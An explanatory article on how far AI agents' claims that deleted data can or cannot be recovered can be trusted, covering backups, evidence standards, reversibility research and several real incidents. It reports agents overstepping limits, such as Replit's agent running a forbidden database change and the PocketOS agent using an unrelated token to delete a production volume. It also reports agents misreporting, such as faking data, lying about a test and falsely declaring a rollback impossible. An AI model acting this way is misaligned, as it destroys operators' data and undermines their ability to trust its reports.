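# Accuracy of AI agents' claims about whether lost data can be recovered

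## Agents, deleted data and the ways data comes back

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands through software tools and reading the results. Programmers and companies use agents to write code, manage servers and change databases, and the agents sometimes delete or damage data that people need. The operator, the person responsible for the affected system, often starts by asking the agent whether the data can be recovered, and the answer can be badly wrong. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit told a user that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. The user then recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported. Other agents have reported backups that did not exist or said they had undone a change when they had not.

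The accuracy of an agent's claim about whether lost data can be recovered depends on where copies of the data are stored, and the agent can't see many of those places.

### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and tools, run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness assembles a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one command or request to a program, database or service. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls and stops when the model returns a message for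 the user.

Suppose a small boat-hire firm keeps its 12,000 customer records in one table of a PostgreSQL database that a hosting company runs. The owner asks an agent to remove some old test accounts. The agent sends a deletion command but leaves out the condition that would have limited it to those accounts, and the database returns `DELETE 12000`. That line, which goes into the agent's prompt, shows how many rows were deleted but not whether anyone has a copy.

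The run record is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during a task. The work report is what the agent tells a person about what it did and found, usually in its closing message. In Bolin's example the work report is one sentence, "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The model writes the report as it writes any other text, with no fixed rule for deriving it from the run record, so the report can omit or contradict what is in the record.

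The model's information about the system comes from its training, its instructions and the results of its tool calls. Training supplies general knowledge of how databases and hosting companies tend to work. The instructions are more specific, but they may include little about the system at hand. Bolin lists what Codex puts into the first prompt: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first), and a note giving the current folder and the type of command line. None of these standard items describes backups. The operator can add instructions that describe the backup arrangements. Unless the operator does so or a tool call returns the information, the model has only its general knowledge to go on.

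A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. During a long task, an agent asked about a deletion it carried out two hours earlier may be working from this condensed version.

### What deletion removes

According to the University of Tartu's *Hidden data and backups*, deleting a file on most file systems only marks its disk space as free, and forensic software can still read the contents until new data overwrites them. An ordinary user can't tell when that happens. Make Tech Easier notes that on solid-state drives, a feature called TRIM can make deleted data unrecoverable much sooner.

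Something similar happens in databases. *Routine Vacuuming*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that when a row is deleted, its old version stays until a clean-up process reclaims the space. The boat firm's 12,000 rows therefore remain on the disk for a while, although ordinary queries no longer return them. If the agent had instead used TRUNCATE, which removes a table's entire contents at once, the database would not have kept the rows even that long.

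Large cloud services delete data in stages. Google Cloud marks data for deletion, waits out any recovery period, then removes the data from its active systems and finally from its backups. In its account of how it retains users' data, Google says the whole process takes around two months, often including up to a month for recovery from mistakes, though backup copies can last up to six months. Making data unreadable is a separate task. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. An agent that has run a delete command usually hasn't done this.

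### Where the copies come from

Traces left on a disk are an unreliable way to recover lost data. Most recoveries depend on a copy that someone arranged beforehand. In *Remediation*, a 2025 essay on what happens after agents go wrong, Vanlightly lists journals of every operation, versioned data and read-only backups among the usual arrangements, and warns that without them there may be nothing left to reverse.

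A backup is a copy that people can load back into the application. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, uses this to distinguish backups from archives, which preserve data for purposes such as audits but cannot go straight back into use. A snapshot captures a whole disk or database at one moment and lacks anything written afterwards. Some systems also offer point-in-time recovery. According to the hosting company Railway's documentation, this can return a database to any moment within a window, not just to fixed snapshot times.

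Version histories keep earlier states of a file or record. Google found that its own helped mainly against corruption and much less against deletion, because some of them discard the earlier states when a user deletes the item.

A rollback returns an entire system to a saved state of this sort. Replit's documentation, as The Stack quoted it in 2025, described a rollback that discarded all changes after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database.

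People also mistake replication for backup. A replicated database keeps several synchronised copies so that the service keeps running if a machine fails. According to Google's chapter, synchronisation will push a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

Finally, the provider, meaning the company that runs the servers, may hold copies of its own that customers never see.

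### Who can reach them

A recovery route is a way to get data back, such as a snapshot, a version history or a request to the provider. Each route is available only to some people, and Google's engineers deliberately build in this difference. Under what they call soft deletion, an application marks data as deleted and hides it from everyone except administrators and support staff, who can restore it within a set period, commonly 15 to 60 days. Under lazy deletion, the data disappears from the customer's application, but the cloud provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. An agent that queried the application's database after a lazy deletion would get the same empty result as if the data no longer existed anywhere.

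With its present permissions, the boat firm's agent can send commands to the database and read the files in one project folder. It could search the folder for an export of the customer table, and might find one from March with 9,000 of the 12,000 customers. It could also check the database for a copy of the table under another name. It cannot open the hosting company's dashboard, so it has no way to list any nightly snapshots there. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about that folder and database.

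Even within one account, whether a customer can undo a deletion can depend on the route used. Until April 2026, a Railway customer who deleted a storage volume (a virtual disk) through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately, with no option to undo it. Railway published its account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), after an agent deleted a customer's production database through the API. The company has since extended the 48 hours to the API.

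The operator, in this case the owner of the boat firm, can log in to the dashboard. If it lists a snapshot from 2 a.m. that day, rolling the whole database back would recover the customers but erase the day's bookings, which are in other tables that the agent never touched. It is safer to restore the snapshot as a separate database, copy the customer table across, and re-enter by hand anyone who signed up after 2 a.m. Under a UK Ministry of Justice procedure for a similar accident, staff connect to the database before the restore to check that it is empty, and again afterwards to check that the data has returned.

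The recovery options an operator finds in the dashboard depend on settings and sometimes on the subscription. Replit's *Data recovery* page offers checkpoint rollback for development databases on every plan. For production databases, which real users depend on, the Core plan keeps seven days of history. Using one recovery option can also remove others. On Railway, for example, restoring a backup removes every newer backup.

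A provider's staff may be able to recover data even when its dashboard lists no backups. In February 2026 an agent destroyed the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, a site for courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He knew that a snapshot ran every night at 2 AM, but the console of his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), showed none. Deleting the database had also deleted its snapshots, but AWS support staff found one that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering a table of more than 1.9 million rows.

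Some recovery methods are designed to require both the customer and the provider. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, a customer who deletes an entire storage bucket (a container for files) must contact Google for help recreating the bucket before restoring its contents.

The boat firm might have less luck with its provider than Grigorev had. In 2026 a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, described losing a live business's bookings, customers and financial records to a single database command, and asked whether Railway held any copy. The customer pointed to Railway's statement that it keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not users set any up. The reply on the support forum was that Railway has safeguards for the deletion of a storage volume, which is an event in its infrastructure,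 but this command had run inside a database that was working normally. Railway had no way to reverse it without backups that the customer had made or switched on. By then the customer was trying to reconstruct the data from the database's files and its internal log of changes. Other providers may have different rules, but under these an operator whose agent deletes one table can be worse off than one whose agent deletes the volume holding the entire database.

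Providers also misjudge whether data can be recovered. In the April 2026 incident, Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Within days it had restored the data, apparently in full. Google's chapter describes a similar case from well before agents existed, in which an email provider declared its users' messages permanently lost and announced several days later that it could recover them.

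### Why operators ask the agent

Operators have ordinary reasons to start by asking the agent whether the data can be recovered, even though many of these routes lie beyond its permissions. The agent ran the command, so it seems the obvious one to ask, and the run record often contains the exact command and its output. Grigorev recalls in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that when he found his database missing, he asked his agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and it answered that the database was gone. That was true, but it didn't establish whether a copy existed.

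The agent also answers immediately, in a conversation that is already open. Grigorev had to move to a more expensive AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, before he could file a technical request. The reply then took about 40 minutes, which is a long wait when a site is down, even though it is quick for a support desk.

Many operators did not build by hand the system they are responsible for. Abdelwahab writes that Railway used to serve mostly engineers, but that many of its users now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the platform's designers had in mind. The Replit user built his application entirely on Replit with its agent's help, according to a press report quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Experienced operators can also lack relevant knowledge. Grigorev teaches Terraform, the infrastructure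 tool whose command wiped out his site, but he did not know that AWS deletes a database's automatic backups along with the database. An operator who has never opened the hosting dashboard may not know that it has a backups page, and will have only the agent's list of options.

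## What a claim about recoverability says and what would support it

A recoverability claim is a statement that lost or changed data can be recovered, cannot be recovered, or already has been. Agents and people usually make such claims briefly and leave out important details. A complete claim has six parts: which data it covers, the point in time the data would be restored to, the recovery method, who can carry it out, how long recovery will remain possible, and what would still be lost or changed afterward.

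### Filling in "it cannot be recovered"

Suppose the boat-hire firm's agent deleted the 12,000 customer records at 3 p.m. and tells the owner, "The customer data cannot be recovered." The 2 a.m. snapshot in the hosting dashboard holds 11,988 of the records, because twelve customers signed up later that day. The agent may be right if "the customer data" means the whole table just before the deletion, since no single copy contains that, but it is wrong if the phrase means the table as of 2 a.m. The owner is unlikely to guess from the agent's statement that the snapshot lacks only twelve customers.

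When an agent says it has gone back to an earlier point, it can be unclear what it has reverted. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how far agents can revise what they have done, separates the agent's context (the text it is working from) from its effects on the outside world. The context can always return to an earlier point, because the harness only has to cut off the later text, but the outside world can return only in part. "I've gone back to before the deletion" could therefore be true of the conversation while the customer table is still empty.

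Even for an unsaved draft, recovery can depend on the method used. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put text into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the page from its address gave an empty text box in all three browsers tested. Restoring the closed tab brought back the exact text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A more elaborate editor was empty after either method in all three browsers. They note that an empty box shows only that these methods failed, not that the text is permanently lost.

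Who can recover data depends partly on how much effort each person can make. A 2025 draft of NIST's guide to erasing storage media distinguishes levels of erasure by the recovery attempts they withstand. "Clear" protects against simple attempts through the interface an ordinary user has, while "purge" must also defeat state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. A laboratory may therefore be able to recover cleared data that the owner cannot. In cloud storage the owner usually has no direct access to the physical disks, so the boat firm could not send them to a laboratory even if traces of the records remained. Its agent has even fewer options. "Cannot be recovered" may accurately describe what the agent can do even when the owner can still restore the table from the dashboard in ten minutes.

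A claim that data can be recovered may be true only for a limited time. If the hosting company keeps snapshots for seven days, "you can recover this" stops being true after a week, so the owner needs to know the date the snapshot will be deleted.

The last part is what remains different after the recovery, such as the bookings that a full rollback would erase. Some actions cannot be reversed exactly. *Revisable by Design* calls such an action compensable if a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. For example, a refund for a mistaken charge returns the customer's money, but the bank statement now shows two transactions.

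A claim with every part filled in might read: "You can restore 11,988 of the 12,000 customer records, as they stood at 2 a.m. today, from the snapshot in the hosting dashboard. It expires next Tuesday. If you restore it as a separate database, today's bookings will stay as they are, and you will need to re-enter the other 12 customers by hand." The boat firm's agent doesn't have the information to write that, but it could write: "I can't restore the records with the commands I have. I found an export from March with 9,000 customers. I can't see the hosting dashboard, so please check whether it lists any backups."

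### True claims and supported claims

A claim is supported if the evidence the agent had found when it made the claim justifies it. A supported claim can still be false, because its truth depends on where copies of the data are.

Suppose the agent tells the owner, without looking, that the hosting company has a snapshot from last night, and it does. The claim is true but unsupported, because the agent could have made it on the same evidence if there had been no snapshot. Suppose instead that the owner gives the agent access to the dashboard, and the agent restores the snapshot into a separate database, checks it and reports that the owner can still restore from the snapshot. An hour later, before anyone has copied the table across, a fault at the hosting company destroys the snapshot, so the claim turns out false even though it was supported.

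False claims and unsupported claims need different remedies. An agent whose supported claim turns out to be false had bad luck or bad information, but making unsupported claims is a bad habit even when they happen to be true. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway's first messages to PocketOS, its customer in the April 2026 incident, turned out to be false. Whether they were also unsupported depends on what Railway's staff had checked before sending them.

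An operator who has just lost data can't wait to find out which claims are true, but can immediately ask what evidence supports each one. Automatic claim checkers similarly compare a claim with the run record. Judging agents only by whether their claims turn out to be true would also reward guessing. If nine in ten of a hosting company's customers have nightly snapshots, an agent that always says "you have a snapshot" will be right for nine customers in ten without checking, and will falsely reassure the tenth. General knowledge does support the weaker statement "hosts like this one usually keep nightly snapshots", which an agent can make as long as it doesn't present it as a fact about this customer's account.

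### One copy against every route

An agent can support the claim that a copy exists by finding one good copy, but to support the claim that nothing can be recovered, it has to rule out every route, including those it can't see. For the boat firm, the routes include the hosting company's copies, the database's log of changes, and whatever the owner has on a laptop or in the firm's newsletter service, most of which the agent can't access.

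The owner is also more likely to discover one kind of error than the other. If the agent reports a snapshot that doesn't exist, the owner finds out when they try to restore it. But if the agent wrongly reports that nothing can be recovered, the owner may stop looking, and a usable snapshot can expire before anyone finds it.

Some negative claims are easy to support, such as "The project folder has no export newer than March," which needs only a careful search of the folder. A broad negative claim can rest on how the data was destroyed. If every copy was encrypted and someone has erased the key, the draft guide from NIST treats the data as unrecoverable without it, although the agent would still need evidence that no other copy of the key or the data exists. Positive claims can also be hard to support. "All the customers are back" is a claim about each of 12,000 records, so a glance at the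 first page of results isn't enough to support it.

A search that finds no copy of the lost data makes it less likely that one exists, but doesn't rule it out. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy exists, and that the agent's search finds an existing copy 60% of the time. In 100 such cases, a copy exists in 50, and the search finds it in 30 of those. The search finds nothing in the other 70 cases, but a copy exists in 20 of them. After a failed search, the chance that a copy exists is therefore 20 in 70, or about 29%.

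In general, if p is the chance of a copy before the search and q is the chance that the search would find it, the chance after an empty search is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The result depends heavily on both numbers. If the hosting company makes nightly snapshots by default, so that p is 90%, the same empty search leaves a 78% chance that a copy exists. Starting from 50%, the search would have to find about 95% of existing copies for an empty result to lower the chance to 5%. Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt could find something the first would miss, so an agent that runs the same command on the same folder three times still leaves a 29% chance that a copy exists.

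People who look for sunken ships and aircraft use the same rule, and one of their cases shows how it can mislead. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the search for an airliner that crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. Its two flight recorders had beacons designed to emit sound under water. Two ships searched for the signals for 31 days and detected none. Allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons, the analysts estimated a 77% chance that the ships would have detected a wreck within 1,730 metres of their path. They therefore cut the probability of each spot within that range to 23% of its earlier value, then rescaled the whole map.

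Searchers found the wreck in April 2011 in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. They had already suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed the beacons never worked. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. They write that it would have been better to estimate the chance of beacon failure and the location of the wreck together.

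An agent's search can fail in a similar way. A command that lists backups may return an empty list because the agent's account lacks permission to see them. Grigorev's AWS console showed no snapshots when one existed. If the search in the invented example has a one-in-four chance of having failed silently, its detection rate drops from 60% to 45%, and the chance that a copy exists despite an empty result rises to about 35%. An agent could test its search by checking whether the command lists a backup that the operator knows exists. Similarly, the sonar crews who later scanned the seabed knew that their equipment worked because it picked up objects as small as oil drums.

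### From remembering a backup to restoring it

A positive claim needs only one good copy, but the evidence that a copy is good comes in very different strengths.

| Evidence | What it shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of making the copy | The agent planned a backup, or wrote that it had made one | The command failed or never ran |
| A listing | The system has an entry with a name, a time and perhaps a size | The copy is empty or damaged, or dates from after the deletion |
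| A readable file | The copy opens and contains customer records | Some records are missing, or the database can't load the file |
| A restore test | This copy loads, and the result contains the expected data | Anything newer than the copy is missing |

Memory comes last because an agent's conversation can contain a line such as "I'll back up the table first" whether or not a backup followed. The output of the backup command is better evidence, and it should be in the run record. But if the harness has condensed the conversation, the agent may still see that line without the output.

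Good tools exist for checking backup files, so it is easy to skip the restore test once a file is known to be readable. One is PostgreSQL's *pg_verifybackup*, which compares a backup with a list that the server wrote when it made the backup. The list includes a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. The tool then confirms that the log records needed for recovery are present and readable. Its manual page still tells users to perform test restores and verify that the resulting databases work and appear to contain the correct data. The tool can't make every check that a running server would. For example, it would miss a server bug that wrote log records with valid checksums but nonsensical instructions. Checksums also wouldn't reveal that a backup ran at 3:05 p.m., five minutes after the deletion, because the file would be an accurate copy of an empty table.

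For the boat firm, a restore test means loading the 2 a.m. snapshot into a separate database and checking its contents. There should be 11,988 customers, the newest of whom signed up shortly before 2 a.m., and the owner should recognise a few of them. A successful test is good evidence about the snapshot tested, but a test from last month is much weaker evidence about last night's snapshot.

Right after a deletion, there may be no time to test a restore, and the only evidence may be a backup listing. The agent can still make a supported claim by reporting only what it knows: "The dashboard lists a snapshot from 2 a.m. Nobody has tried restoring it yet."

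### When an undo command leaves something behind

Agents and operators may also call a change reversible because the software has an undo command for it. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. The earlier state must be recorded in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log of every change may meet only the first requirement.

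They use these requirements to sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They drafted labels with AI assistance for 536 tools that agents can call, then ran experiments to test whether particular undo procedures worked as the labels assumed.

One experiment tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, using four variants of the file that differed in character set and line endings. The first method restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's change. The results were the same for all four variants.

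| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased the later work | Stopped and kept the later work | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later work | Stopped and kept the later work | Stopped and kept the later work |

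In a fourth scenario, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit. The experiment tested three methods in four scenarios on four files, which produced 48 observations. When a saved copy existed, restoring the whole file always brought back the original text, so an agent could truthfully report that the file was exactly as it was before the edit. In two of the scenarios, that report would not mention that a colleague's work had been lost.

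The second experiment used six tools for Git, which records the history of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database program. It covered 16 scenarios with two sets of text each, for 32 observations, and a complete repeat gave the same results. In Git, a commit saves a set of changes to the history, and the documented way to undo one is a "soft reset", which moves the history back. This worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. When a colleague had committed after the agent, resetting by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk.

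A definition from research on automated planning fits the merge case. *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of steps restores the starting state after the action, for every state in the set where the action is possible. When that sequence was a soft reset, the Git commits in the experiment met this definition over ordinary starting states but not over a set that included unfinished merges. Someone who says "You can undo a commit with a soft reset" is therefore making a claim about a set of starting states without specifying the set.

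Similar problems occurred in SQLite. Deleting a table that the agent had just created returned the database to its earlier state, unless the table used AUTOINCREMENT, which numbers rows automatically. In that case an empty internal table remained. If someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then matched its original state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi also tried the ROLLBACK command after the agent's tool had updated some data. It could not reverse the update because the tool had already made the change permanent before returning its result. A reverse update worked when they had saved the earlier values. If someone had since changed the same row, the reverse update left the newer value in place.

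The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular claims and ran everything on small artificial files and databases. They describe the Git and SQLite work as 16 types of scenario, not 64 independent tests. The later edits came one at a time, so the experiments did not test two people writing at once. They also did not cover crashes, expired backups or changes of permission. A failed soft reset does not prove that the merge cannot be restored another way.

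People also disagree about what "restorable" means when it isn't fully defined. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 with the draft label "restorable", kept the label for one of them and moved the other 30 to more serious classes. This review can't measure accuracy, because Sufi is an author of the study and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI suggested them. But the study attributes the differences partly to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change, neither of which the label specifies.

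Public descriptions of agent systems often don't specify these details either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Only two clearly described a way to undo, compensate for or repair an agent's effects, and another 38 did so partially. Retrying the same task didn't count as recovery. One person did most of the coding, the sample wasn't meant to be representative, and the systems may have unpublished recovery arrangements. Still, an agent or operator relying on documents like these often couldn't tell which effects a rollback covers.

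### Old backups, providers' copies and messages already read

Suppose the boat firm's only copy is a month old and contains 11,600 customers. "The customer data can be recovered" is true only of the table as it stood a month ago, but the owner will probably take it to mean the table as it stood this afternoon. Besides the 400 missing customers, the firm would lose any changes of address made since the copy, and customers the owner has deliberately deleted since then would reappear. A supported claim gives the date of the copy and mentions the lost address changes and the reappearing customers.

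The age of a backup matters much less if a record of later changes survives. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system that logged each user's requests before they reached the mail server. After a mistake, the operator could return the storage to an earlier point, repair the fault and replay the logged requests, so that later messages came back too. If the boat firm had a month-old backup and a log of every change since, someone could rebuild the table as it stood at 2:59 p.m. by replaying the log up to the deletion.

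Suppose that only the hosting company's staff can reach the one remaining copy. The agent and the owner can each truthfully say "I can't restore this", but it would be false to say "this can't be restored". Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the data is "hard to recover" rather than irreversible, because recovery needs another person. Until the company replies, neither the agent nor the owner has the evidence to say that the data is gone or that it will come back. If the company's documentation says that it keeps deleted databases for some days, the agent can support the claim "the hosting company may still have a copy, so contact them today". Even if a copy exists, the company has to be willing to restore it.

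For the last case, suppose the agent, while updating the firm's public notice about winter opening hours, overwrites it with the wrong dates, and forty customers read it before the agent restores the original text. "I've restored the notice" is true and supported, but "I've undone the mistake" is false, because some customers may have made plans around the wrong dates. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about snapshots, which can restore an agent's files but can't unsend a notification it sent to someone outside.

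Brown and Patterson faced this problem in their e-mail system, where a repair could change or remove a message that a user had already read. The system could freely alter data that nobody outside it had seen, but had to manage any inconsistency in data that someone had. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. When a change triggers a notification as a side effect, they class it by whether the change itself can be reversed, and they acknowledge that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer guidance. For the boat firm, the agent could say that it has restored the notice, that the wrong dates were public for two hours, and that the owner may want to send out a correction.

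## Wrong claims that data is gone for good

In July 2025, the Replit agent made specific claims about what its user could recover and wrongly ruled out a rollback. In the PocketOS case of April 2026, most of the claims about recovery came from people. The agent called the deletion irreversible only in passing, while explaining its own misconduct.

### Replit's "impossible" rollback

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent part of that July building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. He had already stopped trusting its reports. On July 17, his eighth day, he posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and had lied about a test, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

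The deletion came at about the same time, when the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's structure to match the app's code. Lemkin's instructions had ruled out any change without explicit permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that the agent listed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies as lost. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the entire database. At his request, it rated the severity of its mistake 95 out of 100.

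The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's account, in which the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the agent also denied that any automatic backups existed. The agent was wrong on every point. Replit's documentation could have settled what the rollback covers, but the agent would have needed to look at the stored versions to know whether any had survived. Lemkin posted screenshots but, as The Stack points out, not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent checked anything before it answered.

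Lemkin at first believed the claim that a rollback was impossible. He wrote "No ability to rollback," and Analytics India Magazine repeated this as fact. He then tried the rollback and it worked. LatestLY's copies of his posts date both the one announcing the deletion and the one reporting the rollback to July 18, while The Register dates the later post to July 19, so the false claim seems to have stood for a day or two at most. Even so, SaaStr wrote in its own account that the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

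Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while the report quoted by the University of Alicante credits Replit. Both could be describing the same event, since Lemkin used a feature that Replit built. The app was a demonstration, so little was at stake commercially, but heise online notes that the deleted records were real.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on July 20 that the deletion was unacceptable. He said that Replit had backups and that one click would restore a project's entire state, and explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

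### What Replit had published about rollbacks

The right answer was already public. Replit's quick-start page said that a rollback reversed database changes, and Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, had explained the mechanism two months before the deletion. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes the steps. Neon records every change to a database and keeps the history, typically for up to seven days. Each checkpoint in a Replit project corresponds to a moment in that history. When a user rolls back, Replit asks Neon for a branch, which is a working copy of the database as it stood at that moment. Replit then replaces the current database with the branch and restores the matching code.

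Under that design, a command that empties the tables is another change in the history, and the earlier states remain. The agent could wipe the current database without touching the versions it said it had destroyed. Soto also describes a preview feature in which the user picks a checkpoint, Neon starts a temporary copy, and the user can try the old version of the app without changing the current one. A user who doubted the agent could therefore have tested its claim without risking the remaining data.

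If Lemkin had believed the agent until the end of July, the history from before the deletion would typically have expired after seven days, and the agent's false claim would have become true.

According to both SaaStr and Masad, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollbacks. On August 1, Replit announced that the agent could now read its documentation. The missing documentation explains why the agent lacked evidence, but not why it gave a definite answer when it could have said it didn't know whether the rollback covered the database.

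The correct answer has since changed. Replit now says that a rollback does not change the database unless the user selects an extra option, and that restoring a production database is a separate procedure. An agent that learned from accounts of the Lemkin case that Replit's rollback restores the database could now wrongly tell a user that a rollback alone will recover their data.

Two published accounts still contain the false claim that Lemkin's data was lost for good. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* states that Replit had no rollback features for Lemkin to use and that everything was lost. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose AI-written summary refers to permanent data loss.

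### PocketOS and its missing three months

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The founder, Crane, published a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data was still missing.

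The agent doesn't mention backups in the text that Crane published, though readers of the press coverage could easily think it had declared them destroyed. Crane had asked it why it deleted the volume, and it answered with a list of the rules it had broken. It quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible" commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. It then described deleting a database volume as the most destructive, irreversible action possible, far worse than the commands in the rule.

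That is a recoverability claim with very little support. The agent didn't identify a copy, a method or a person who might carry out the recovery, and it admitted that it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The claim was partly right, because Railway then offered customers no way to undo a deletion made through the API. Neither the agent nor Crane could reverse it, but Railway could.

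Crane himself wrote that the volume's backups were lost with it and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. He had good reason to think so, because according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's dashboard would have seemed to confirm it because, as Abdelwahab explains, the API deletion spread to the entries for the backups and made them look unavailable. Crane's claim was supported for the copies he could reach himself, but it would have misled anyone who took it to cover Railway's copies as well.

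| Who | What they said about recovery | Evidence behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Deleting a volume is irreversible | None that it reported | Railway reversed the deletion |
| Crane | The backups went with the volume, and the newest recoverable one was three months old | Railway's documentation | Railway recovered the recent data |
| Railway, in the first 30 hours | Neither yes nor no, by Crane's account | An unfinished investigation | The recovery succeeded |
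| Railway, by April 27 | The data is back | The restored database | Crane announced it publicly |

In his post, written at the time, Crane complained that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He guessed that either the answer was no and Railway was working out how to say so, or it had no way of recovering data at that level and was scrambling to build one. Tom's Hardware summarised the early exchanges as indicating that Railway was unable to recover the database, but Crane is the better source for what Railway told him, and by his account the company never made a false claim.

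Railway has not said exactly which copy it used to restore the data. In its statement to Live Science, quoted in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company mentioned both customers' own backups and its disaster backups.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes, so he can't have lost the data by asking for help too late. Because he didn't know whether the data could be recovered, he restored the three-month-old backup and spent all of Saturday helping rental firms piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Drivers were already arriving to collect cars that the firms had no record of renting to them. The payment system kept billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out.

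The rental firms needed some of this work regardless of what Railway found, because the drivers couldn't wait until Monday. Railway's recovery presumably made much of the planned longer-term reconciliation unnecessary, and anything the firms had entered in the old backup over the weekend would then have had to be combined with the recovered database.

### Statements that a database or a file has gone

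An agent can also report a loss accurately but leave the operator wrongly believing that the data can't be recovered. Claude Code correctly told Alexey Grigorev that the DataTalks.Club database was gone, and it made no claim about copies. Grigorev paid for AWS support because he knew about a nightly snapshot that the console failed to list. To an operator who didn't know about the snapshot, both the agent's report and the console would have suggested that the data was lost, leaving no particular reason to pay for support.

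An incident with Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, is harder to classify. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* describes how Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it in July 2025 to move some files into a new folder, and the files disappeared. The agent said that the command to create the folder had probably failed, and that it had then misread the failed moves as successful and sent the files to "an unknown location". It added that security restrictions stopped it from searching outside the project folder, and called the failure irreversible.

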